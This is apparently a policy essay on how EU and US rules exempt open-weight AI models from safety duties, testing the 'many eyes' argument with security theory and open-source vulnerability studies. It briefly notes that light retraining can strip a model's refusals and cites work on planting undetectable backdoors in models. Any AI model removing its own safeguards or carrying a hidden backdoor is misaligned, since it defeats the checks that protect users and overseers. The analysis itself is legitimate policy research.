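# Transparency as a Substitute for Safety Obligations in AI Law

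## What the rules excuse when a model is released openly

The behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) model depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that its developer sets by training it on data. A developer who keeps the weights private and offers the model through a website or programming interface can monitor its use, change the model or withdraw it. The developer loses that control by publishing the weights, because anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. A model released this way is called open-weight, whether or not its training data and code are public. A fully open model also comes with its training code, training data and documentation, so outsiders can study how the developer made it as well as how it behaves.

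Some lawmakers and governments ask less of developers who release their models openly. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains several exemptions for open releases. In the United States, officials reportedly left open-weight models out of the voluntary testing framework they finished in August 2026. One argument for this lighter treatment, the many-eyes argument, comes from open-source software. It holds that people find and fix flaws in something public because so many of them can inspect it. On this view, outsiders check a published model's safety, which a regulator would otherwise have to require the developer to do.

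How strong the argument for an exemption must be depends on what the rule excuses. Some duties concern information, such as writing documentation, giving it to a regulator or customer, or publishing a summary. Others are safety obligations, meaning duties to assess, test, reduce or report a model's risks. Letting a developer publish the weights instead of keeping a file for the regulator is a fairly modest exemption. Excusing the developer from finding out whether the model can help someone break into a computer network is a much larger one, because outsiders would then have to do that work after release.

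### AI systems under Article 2(12)

The AI Act treats systems and models separately. A system is a finished application, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained component inside it. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four provisions that favour open-source developers: Article 2(12) for systems, Article 25(4) for components, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) for general-purpose models.

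Article 2(12) has the widest wording of the four. In the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences". This exclusion does not cover high-risk systems or systems that fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or under Article 50. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, high-risk systems include those used for employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and critical infrastructure, and Article 50 contains the duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes.

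Few of the Act's duties apply to systems outside the three excepted groups, apart from a general duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI. Article 2(12) therefore mostly exempts open-source developers from rules that would not have burdened them anyway. A hospital supplier who publishes a high-risk diagnostic system under an open licence still has to meet the high-risk requirements.

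Article 25(4) of the Act normally requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to give the company that builds it the information and help it needs to meet its safety obligations. Makers of open-source tools and components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Under Recital 89, they should instead be encouraged to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model or dataset. The company that builds the system keeps its own safety obligations but has no legal claim to an exempt supplier's help in meeting them.

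### General-purpose models under Articles 53 and 54

The EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models matter more. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Stricter rules apply to systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

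| Duty of the developer | Open model without systemic risk | Open systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Lifted | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the Union if based outside it, Article 54 | Lifted | Applies |
| Adopt a copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
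| Publish a summary of the training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
| Cooperate with the authorities, Article 53(3) | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, Article 55 | No such duty, open or closed | Applies |

Of the duties lifted for openly released models, technical documentation is the closest to safety. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documentation must cover the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. The developer must keep it up to date and provide it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. Article 53 does not require any particular test. The exemption removes the duty to record testing, and authorities lose the document from which they could most easily learn whether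 the developer tested the model at all. The Commission can still request information under Article 91, but an exempt developer may have no documentation ready.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the information on use should cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system. These disclosures give companies that want to build on the model much of the information that Article 53(1)(b) would otherwise require the developer to provide. They give regulators less, because the developer can meet these conditions without publishing any evaluation results.

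Training data is also missing from the list. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the Act's definition of open source minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical possibility of reproducing the model. An open-weight model can therefore qualify without being fully open. The European Commission's *Recital 104* acknowledges that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or compliance with copyright law, so open developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Lawmakers did not apply the same reasoning to test results, which an open release does not necessarily reveal either.

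Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, counts only the two lifted duties in Article 53. Article 54(6) lifts a third, so the foreign developer of an exempt model does not have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative's role is more than administrative. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must verify that the documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years and answer requests from the AI Office. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must also end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

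### Licences and money

A model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission considers that a licence withholding any of these rights does not meet the Act's definition, which would exclude many models that the press calls open source. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution, and requiring a further licence once a service passes a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences contained a clause of the last kind, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

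The guidelines allow a developer to verify the identity of people who download the model, provided that the check does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. A developer who takes neither precaution still qualifies for the exemption.

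Money can also end the exemption. Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, a component that someone provides for a price or otherwise monetises should not benefit, though placing it in an open repository does not count as monetisation. The guidelines apply the principle to common business models:

- A developer loses the relief by charging for commercial use while academic use is free, by making users buy support in order to get the model, or by hosting the model exclusively on its own site behind a fee or beside paid advertisements.
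- Optional paid services, including premium versions with extra features, do no harm as long as the model stays freely available and usable without them.
- Requiring users' personal data in exchange for access counts as monetisation, unless the developer processes the data strictly for the model's security and without commercial gain.
- Transactions between microenterprises do not count.

These tests depend on how freely the model can circulate. They don't require anyone competent to have examined it, and a model can qualify just as easily if nobody ever downloads it.

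### Where the exemption stops

None of the exemptions for open general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. According to Recital 104, transparency and an open-source licence "should not be considered to be a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" for such models. An open model with systemic risk is therefore subject to the same safety obligations as a closed one. The chart in Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists these as evaluation that includes adversarial testing, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, monitoring and reporting of serious incidents, and adequate cybersecurity.

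The Act itself gives a reason for more caution with open releases. A developer has to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and Recital 112, in the copy that Mishcon de Reya hosts, describes early notice as especially important before an open-source release, because measures to ensure compliance may be more difficult to implement afterwards. If a test in the month after launch shows that a closed model gives dangerous help, the developer can change the service the same day, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights cannot change the copies people have saved.

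Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that, as of September 2026, Meta had released its most capable model, Muse Spark 1.3, but had not decided whether to publish the weights. If the model counts as a systemic-risk model, publishing the weights would not exempt Meta from any of the duties in the table.

The boundary depends first on training compute, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as carrying systemic risk, but if it does so after an open release, the duties begin when the weights are already in circulation. Under the guidelines, someone who alters a model normally becomes the legally responsible provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10^23 operations for a model that took 10^24 to train.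 The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this threshold. Someone who lightly retrains a model to stop it refusing harmful requests will usually stay far below it, so no new provider will owe the duties for the altered version.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify compliance, but left the exemptions for general-purpose models unchanged. The European Commission marks altered passages in its consolidated text of 27 July, and Article 53 is not marked. Cooley also lists the obligations in Articles 51 to 56 among those the amendments did not change, and says the AI Office's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. Article 2(12) keeps its exceptions for high-risk systems and for systems under Articles 5 and 50.

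Changes elsewhere in the Act have given most stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 to comply, and high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. Open-source systems in either group are still outside the exclusion, but they get the same extra time to comply.

The Omnibus also widened Article 5, which has no exemption for open-source systems. The new prohibition covers certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to Cooley. A provider breaks the rule by offering a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list cleaning the training data,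 training the model to refuse, and filtering its output among the possible safeguards. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must respond with measures that are reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)".

This is a different kind of accommodation from the one in Article 53(2). The lawmakers adjusted developers' duties after release to match what an open developer can still do, and kept the requirement for safeguards before release.

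### The American testing framework

In the United States, by contrast, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, the order provides for a 30-day review, whereas an earlier draft required 90 days of testing. White House staff presented the resulting framework to technology companies on 4 August.

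People briefed at those meetings described the framework to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Open models are not covered, and the sources said the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release.

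*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy who said the vetting would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Accounts differ on whether the exemption extends beyond US companies' models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described an exemption for models made by US companies. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials had told American companies that their Chinese competitors' open-weight models would also be exempt from testing. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open-weight models could still face review later if their capabilities took a leap.

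All of this comes from anonymous briefings, because the White House kept the framework's text private. In September, more than 25 organisations asked for it to be published, and it was still unpublished on the 10th, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so many of the developers who benefit from the exemption had never seen it.

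The American exemption removes no legal duty, since no developer has to submit a model, but in substance it goes further than the European one. It excuses open models from pre-release testing itself, including any that match the closed models under review, and none of these reports mentions anything that an open developer must publish in return. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that open weights can make a model easier to evaluate but can also make a capable one harder to control. Recital 112 responds to that loss of control in the opposite way to the American exemption, by asking for earlier contact with developers who plan an open release.

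### Software stewards and a Chinese draft

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is a closer precedent for relief that keeps some safety duties in place. It sets security requirements for software and connected devices, but does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also creates a separate category, the open-source software steward, for foundations and similar bodies that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use.

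A steward has lighter duties than a manufacturer. It must have a documented cybersecurity policy that covers the handling of vulnerabilities, and it must cooperate with the authorities. To the extent that it helps develop a product, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Authorities cannot impose administrative fines on it. Manufacturers who put the open-source code into their products must check the components they use and report any vulnerability they find to whoever maintains the component. The reporting duties began to apply in September 2026, and most of the rest will follow in December 2027.

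Legal scholars in China have proposed similar conditional relief in a model AI law, a draft with no legal force. A group centred on the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences circulated the second version in 2024. Under that version, someone who shares code modules for free would not be liable if they clearly explain the modules' functions and security risks. A developer who gives away a whole open-source AI system could have its liability reduced or removed if it shows that it had a compliance system meeting national standards and had taken safety measures.

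### The reasons for the relief

Outside scrutiny is only one of the reasons behind these rules, and hardly the main one in the official texts. *Recital 102*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, begins with research, innovation and economic growth. It then states that models with public weights, architecture and usage information "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness". The European Commission repeats both points in its guidelines and uses the transparency point to explain why the exemption covers transparency duties in particular. The wording creates a legal presumption about what information is available, not about whether anyone will examine it or whether developers will fix the problems found.

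Competition appears to matter more in Washington. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration may want more American open models after the attention Chinese ones received. Dahlkamp and colleagues described officials as trying to contain security risks without regulating so heavily that the country loses the technology race to Beijing, and observed that open models did not yet match the best American systems. That gap is a reason to test open models less for now, but the reason weakens as they catch up, which may be why Xinhua's sources did not rule out later review.

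Another argument for the exemptions is that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Nobody can monitor or recall every private copy, so a duty to do either would be pointless, and the Omnibus provision on corrective measures reflects that limit. The argument does not extend to testing before release. Open developers control a model as fully as closed developers do until they publish it, and publication then removes most chances to correct a mistake.

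Innovation and competition can justify an exemption even if it makes models somewhat less safe, because they are benefits to weigh against the lost safety. The many-eyes argument is that publication itself makes models safer, so it depends on what outsiders actually do. Defending the European exemption this way would require showing fairly little, because the Act imposes no testing duty on the exempted models in the first place. Public weights would only have to make up for the lack of a documentation file, a package of information for other companies and a representative. Defending the American exemption would require showing that outsiders who start after release can replace a government review that takes place before it.

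## Why public access might or might not expose flaws: the theory

### Raymond's claim

The many-eyes argument began as an explanation of why Linux worked. Linus Torvalds started Linux, a free operating system, around 1991 and developed it in public with volunteers, sometimes releasing more than one new version in a day. In *Release Early, Release Often*, the programmer Eric Raymond set out what he thought Torvalds was relying on. If a program has enough testers and co-developers, he argued, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. His shorter version, which he named Linus's Law, became the slogan: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

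Raymond first wrote that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the harder part. Raymond accepted the correction but maintained that both steps tend to happen fast.

He gave several reasons why having more people helps. People use a program in different ways and know different things, so a bug that baffles its author may be obvious to someone else. Contributors also select themselves, because anyone who sends in a reasonable fix has already cared enough to use the software and learn how it works. They also hardly need to coordinate. A team of 50 where everyone talks to everyone has 1,225 pairs of people to keep informed. In a typical open-source project, hundreds of outsiders report to a core of one to three developers and seldom deal with each other.

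Raymond (2002) argues in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that bug reports are usually more useful when users can read the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Users who cannot read it tend to report symptoms and leave out what a developer needs to reproduce them, while someone who can read it may point to the faulty line. For the most complex bugs, he expected many people searching at once to do better than a few more skilled people searching in turn, because nobody can tell beforehand which route to the bug is short.

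Raymond's evidence was Linux itself, which he thought would have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs if the law were false. That supports the law for ordinary bugs, which annoy the people who run into them. A security hole is different, because a program can contain one and still do everything its users want. The law also doesn't specify how many people are "enough", so its defenders can always explain a bug that survives for years by saying too few people looked.

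### Six conditions

Several things have to go right between publishing a model and making it safer. Disclosure improves safety only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. The developer discloses enough for outsiders to see the flaw or test for it.
2. Someone competent looks.
3. They find the flaw.
4. They report it to someone who can act on it, instead of ignoring or exploiting it.
5. A repair reaches users.
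6. All this happens before serious harm.

The sequence can fail at any of its six conditions. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. The EU exemption for general-purpose models secures part of the first condition and none of the other five.

### How long a flaw survives

In a simple model, the chance that a flaw goes unnoticed depends heavily on how many people look for it. If each reviewer finds a particular flaw at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance that one reviewer has still missed it after t years is e^(-rt). If n reviewers work independently, their chances of missing it multiply, so the chance that all of them have missed it is e^(-nrt).

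The table takes r as 0.001, which means that a single reviewer would need 1,000 years on average.

| Independent reviewers | Chance that the flaw survives two years | Average time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 100 years |
| 100 | 82% | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 1 year |

The rate is only an illustration, and studies of real software give a better idea of how fast people find flaws. But the formula explains how Raymond could be right about Linux while a small project with equally public code gets almost no benefit. Finding the flaw sooner also takes more reviewers. A 95% chance of finding it within two years takes about 1,500 reviewers, and the same chance within a month takes about 36,000.

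The number n counts the people who review a model, not everyone who downloads it. Someone who uses a model to summarise contracts may notice that it gets dates wrong, and in that sense Raymond is right that more users find more bugs. But that person will probably never learn whether the model can help design a weapon, because they will never ask. Their r for that flaw is close to zero, so a million users like them add almost nothing to the chance of finding it. For that flaw, n is the number of people who test for it.

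The formula also assumes that reviewers miss things independently. Suppose instead that half of all flaws are fairly easy to find, with r at 0.002, and that the other half lie where no reviewer thinks to look. The average rate is still 0.001, but with 1,000 reviewers about 51% of flaws survive two years, compared with 13.5% before. Adding reviewers of the same kind can never bring the share of surviving flaws below 50%.

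Engineers tested a similar independence assumption when they tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. With three versions, two correct ones can outvote a faulty one, as long as the versions rarely fail together. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined 27 versions written at two universities. Each was extremely reliable on its own, but inputs that made more than one version fail were substantially more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concluded that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software on which lives depend.

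Some inputs are hard for everybody, so people who have never spoken to each other still make mistakes in the same places. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that much of this theory also applies to people searching for faults in a single program. But deliberately different methods can do even better than independent ones, so a dozen reviewers with different training may find more flaws than a hundred who run the same standard tests.

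Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) returned to the subject because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. They also make it cheap to add reviewers. But a thousand runs of one AI reviewer may count as far fewer than a thousand in the formula, because all the runs share the same training.

### Who volunteers to look

Reviewing a model takes time, but everyone who relies on the model benefits whether or not they helped. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described this situation as a game. Each of n people decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to do a job that costs c. If at least one person does it, everyone gets a benefit b, which is larger than c; otherwise, everyone gets nothing.

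*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) gives the solution when all players follow the same strategy. A volunteer always gets b − c, while someone who holds back gets b unless all the others hold back too. In equilibrium both choices must have the same expected payoff, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better one. The payoffs are equal when the chance that all n − 1 others hold back is c/b. Each person therefore holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody volunteers is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

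If the effort of doing the job is worth half the benefit each person gets from having it done, two people leave it undone 25% of the time and ten people leave it undone 46% of the time. In the group of ten, each person volunteers only about 7% of the time, and the larger number of people does not make up for that. As the group grows further, the chance that nobody acts approaches 50%.

Real people do better than this. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once, with a benefit of 10 euros and a volunteering cost of either 5 or 8 euros. In a group of 103 people facing the lower cost, 21% volunteered, while the theory predicts less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, although only four groups were larger than 15. But a third of the groups of three had no volunteer at the lower cost, and well over half had none at the higher cost. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017),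 in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, likewise found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

One explanation is that some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave participants the chance to pay to help someone who had missed out on a bonus. Depending on the conditions, between 15% and 36% preferred to be the one who paid, even if someone else was willing. The researchers think such people explain how Linux and Wikipedia get written. But when the cost of helping anonymously rose from $1 to $4, the share of eager helpers fell from 22% to 15%, and the share who would refuse even if nobody else stepped in rose from 21% to 40%.

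Somebody will therefore probably look at a popular open-weight model. That may not be enough, because the game needs only one volunteer, but one reviewer seldom finds a hard flaw. At the rate used in the table, a single reviewer has a 99.8% chance of not finding the flaw within two years. Bergstrom and colleagues themselves say that eager helpers solve the problem only where the task does not need widespread participation. A serious safety test also costs far more than a few dollars, and most people could not do one even if they had the money.

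Payment lowers c, the net cost of acting. With ten people, reducing c from half of the benefit to a tenth cuts the chance that nobody acts from 46% to 8%. If payment covers the whole cost, reviewers have no reason to hold back. Rewarding only confirmed flaws does less, since reviewers still bear the cost of a search that finds nothing. Public credit may also help. In Bergstrom's study, naming the donors raised the share of eager helpers from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1.

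Assigning the job to someone removes the dilemma, because that person has nobody else to wait for. Players who can talk can arrange this among themselves, and Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only in the version of the game that allows free communication. A safety obligation assigns the job by law, making the developer responsible for looking for flaws. Exempting the developer leaves the job to volunteers.

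### When openness helps attackers as much

Attackers can study a published system too. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He explained the result and its limits in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

Suppose hiding the source code makes every flaw five times harder to find. An attacker then needs 50 minutes to find a flaw that would have taken ten. But the testers before release were slowed just as much, so they removed fewer flaws and left more for the attacker. In a large system, further testing causes failures at a rate of roughly K/t, where t is the testing done so far and K depends on the original quality of the code. If hiding the code makes flaws λ times harder to find, the effective testing time falls to t/λ, and the failure rate for an attacker with full access rises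 to λK/t. But the attacker without that access works λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t.

The proof assumes that there are many independent flaws, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. It also assumes that testers and attackers have the same access. A developer has an advantage if its staff can read the code and attackers cannot, although Anderson expected this advantage to disappear in commercial software once tens of thousands of outside testers had joined a few dozen insiders. The advantage could last longer for a closed AI model if insiders with full access continue to do most of the useful testing.

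Anderson's main interest was in the ways that reality breaks this balance, and several of them favour attackers:

- Repairs are slow. IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems only the eighth time someone reported them, and most network attacks when Anderson wrote used flaws for which a patch already existed.
- An attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose that a system has a million flaws and that each takes a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so there is only about a 0.1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.
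- Attackers can concentrate on neglected parts. Volunteers mostly fix what irritates them, and few want to check the driver for a smartcard reader as thoroughly as a hostile government might. Anderson's point is that assurance comes from the scrutiny a component actually gets, not from what it could get in theory.
- Flaws can be related. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs went largely unexamined for years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon followed and made the technology largely ineffective.

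Other differences favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when strangers will read their work, and users of open software may be better at reporting faults. Companies often keep quiet about flaws until someone threatens to publish them. A company's paid testers are often worse at finding flaws than competitors or ambitious students. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. He inferred that better code or more effective testing had made up for Linux having fewer users.

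Given his theorem, neither side of the argument over exemptions can make its case just by pointing out that outsiders or criminals can inspect the weights. Each side must show which group learns more from access and can act on it sooner, and the answer may vary by type of flaw.

### Secrecy against first and repeated attacks

Computer experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire argued that each slogan is right in its own setting, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

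| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: disclosure makes little difference | Open source: disclose |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh one effect against the other |

An example from Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), shows why software often fits the open-source model. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first trespasser on a path, but it will not stop the next one if the first survives and tells others where it is. Attackers can easily try a mass-market program repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, so hiding its defences delays them only briefly. Disclosure then gives attackers little extra help, and it helps defenders most when they are numerous and scattered and cannot be warned privately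 or ordered to install a fix.

The argument for openness assumes that disclosure gives attackers little information, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. According to a London School of Economics blog post on the study, the total number of attacks was about the same because attacks also ended sooner. The researchers attribute this to disclosure also speeding up countermeasures.

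A company that offers an AI model through its own website also faces repeated attacks that take little effort, so keeping its safeguards secret will not protect it for long. But in Swire's example of trespassers on a path, the owner has two other defences. The owner can fill in old pits and dig new ones between visits, and can install hidden cameras, which record trespassers without alerting them. The developer of a closed model can similarly change its filters and monitor users, and would give up both defences by publishing the weights.

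Developers decide what to publish for competitive reasons as well as security ones. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the wish to win customers as a separate motive from the wish to be secure. A company may publish a model's weights to attract other developers but keep the training data private so that rivals cannot copy it. Releasing the weights without the data would be enough for the EU exemption, even if outsiders needed the data to trace a flaw.

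### How weights differ from source code

Publishing weights does give reviewers better tools. With black-box access, they can only send a model queries and read its answers. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights and internal workings, so they can calculate which small changes to a query would alter the answer, or retrain the model to see what it can do without its safeguards. In the discovery model, better tools mean a higher r.

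They still cannot check the model line by line as they would a program, because one weight among billions means nothing by itself. Nobody can go through the weights one by one and find where a model learned to give dangerous advice. Reviewers therefore still depend largely on choosing inputs and observing the outputs, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The helpful report that Raymond described, which points to a particular line of code, has no simple equivalent for a model. If the model is fully open, reviewers can also search the training data for a likely cause of a flaw.

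Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer using certain simple training methods can plant a flaw that no feasible inspection will detect, even one with access to all the weights and training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. An outsider who finds a bug in Linux can propose a change of a few lines, and others can check it. The usual remedy for a model's bad behaviour is more training, which takes data and computing power and may change other behaviour. Someone then has to test the new version.

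Published software and published models differ most in what happens to old copies. Neither can be recalled, but people who run vulnerable software are usually the ones attackers will harm, so they have a reason to install the patch. The same is true of some faults in models. A company whose model writes insecure code will want the corrected version, and having many reviewers may help it as much as Raymond hoped.

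Someone who uses a model to plan attacks has the opposite incentive and will keep the version that helps when the developer releases a safer one. The danger therefore remains even if everyone else updates. Raymond could recommend early and frequent releases because a bad one did limited damage before the next replaced it. But a new release of an open-weight model does not replace the old one for the people most likely to misuse it. Reviewers who discover a dangerous capability after release can still help the developer build a safer successor and warn potential victims to strengthen their defences.

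## Statistical studies of security flaws in open-source software

Projects such as Linux and Firefox have published their code, their fixes and many of their security flaws for decades, so researchers can check how well public scrutiny has worked for them. Anyone can read all of the source code, so these projects meet the first of the six conditions. The studies therefore provide evidence about the other five, which concern whether competent people look at the code, find the flaws and report them, and whether fixes reach users before serious harm occurs.

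Most of the studies count vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. Researchers take their data from public registers such as the US National Vulnerability Database, where an entry normally has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. A flaw appears in these registers only after somebody has found and disclosed it.

### Open and closed packages

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared 17 widely used software packages, eight open-source and nine closed-source. Most had a counterpart that did the same job (Firefox and Internet Explorer, for example). Schryen collected the flaws published up to January 2009 and checked a month later whether the vendors had patched them.

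| Median across packages | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical severity of a flaw, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws that were highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share of flaws still unpatched | 17.6% | 30.4% |

Open packages did better on all three measures, but the differences in severity were not statistically significant. If open and closed software were alike, a gap at least this large would appear 11% of the time for typical severity and 6% of the time for the share of highly severe flaws. A comparison of 17 packages can easily miss a real difference, so Schryen's result is only weak evidence that the two kinds of software are equally secure.

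Schryen concluded that patching depends more on the vendor's policy than on whether the code is public. Microsoft had left 4% of the known flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, but 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7. Among the open packages, the unpatched share ranged only from about 5% for the email program Thunderbird to 26% for the Apache web server, and Schryen noted that open development seemed to prevent extremely bad patching. This supports the first half of the fifth condition, but a repair also has to reach users, and Schryen had no data on how many installed the patches.

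Raymond credited Linux's success to letting any volunteer contribute. Schryen compared open-source projects that work this way with those controlled by a small group, and found no difference in how their published flaws accumulated over time.

The number of known flaws is a poor measure of security. Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 came out within a week of each other in October 2006, and by early 2009 the database listed 167 flaws for Firefox and 74 for Internet Explorer. Firefox may have had worse code, or more people may have been searching it for flaws. The record of the OpenSSL encryption library is similarly ambiguous. Activity on the project surged after the Heartbleed flaw, and its developers fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. The shorter list from earlier years may only mean that few people had looked.

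### Files with many developers and reviewers

Comparing files within a single program avoids some of these problems. In 2009, Meneely and Williams compared files in the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 to see whether many developers make code safer or interfere with each other's work. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a known vulnerability than files that fewer developers had changed. Files that separate groups had worked on independently were also more likely to have one.

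These results are based on how many people changed a file, and each change can add a mistake. Central and complicated files also need more changes than simple ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the risk of many people editing code than about the effect of many people reading it.

Data from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, bear more directly on the many-eyes argument because they include code reviews, in which other developers read a change before the project accepts it. Researchers analysed 159,254 reviews, 185,948 commits (recorded changes to the code) and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had reviewed fixes for earlier vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities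 were also more likely when reviewers were unfamiliar with their collaborators.

More reviewers probably did not cause the flaws. A project may well send its riskiest files to more people, and controlling for size doesn't fully correct for that. The same bias makes the finding about experience more convincing. A sensible project would also send risky files to experienced reviewers, so those files should have had more flaws, but they had fewer. For the second condition, then, it seems to matter a great deal who reviews the code, and adding reviewers does not make up for a lack of experience.

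Datta, Sarkar and colleagues (2014), in *How many eyeballs does a bug need?*, studied how quickly 73 developers resolved 1,016 bugs in the Android operating system. They linked developers who were responsible for similar bugs. Each additional link was associated with bugs being resolved about 3.3 days sooner on average. Developers who connected otherwise separate colleagues tended to take longer, but the evidence for this is weak, because the estimate is only 1.7 times its standard error and so is not statistically significant in the usual two-sided test.

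The faster repairs weakly support Raymond's expectation that a fix would be obvious to someone. But the model explained only 17% of the variation in repair times, and most of the bugs were ordinary. Datta and colleagues also left out bugs that only one developer had commented on or that took more than a year to resolve, which are the bugs most likely to show what happens when nobody pays attention.

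### How long vulnerabilities survive

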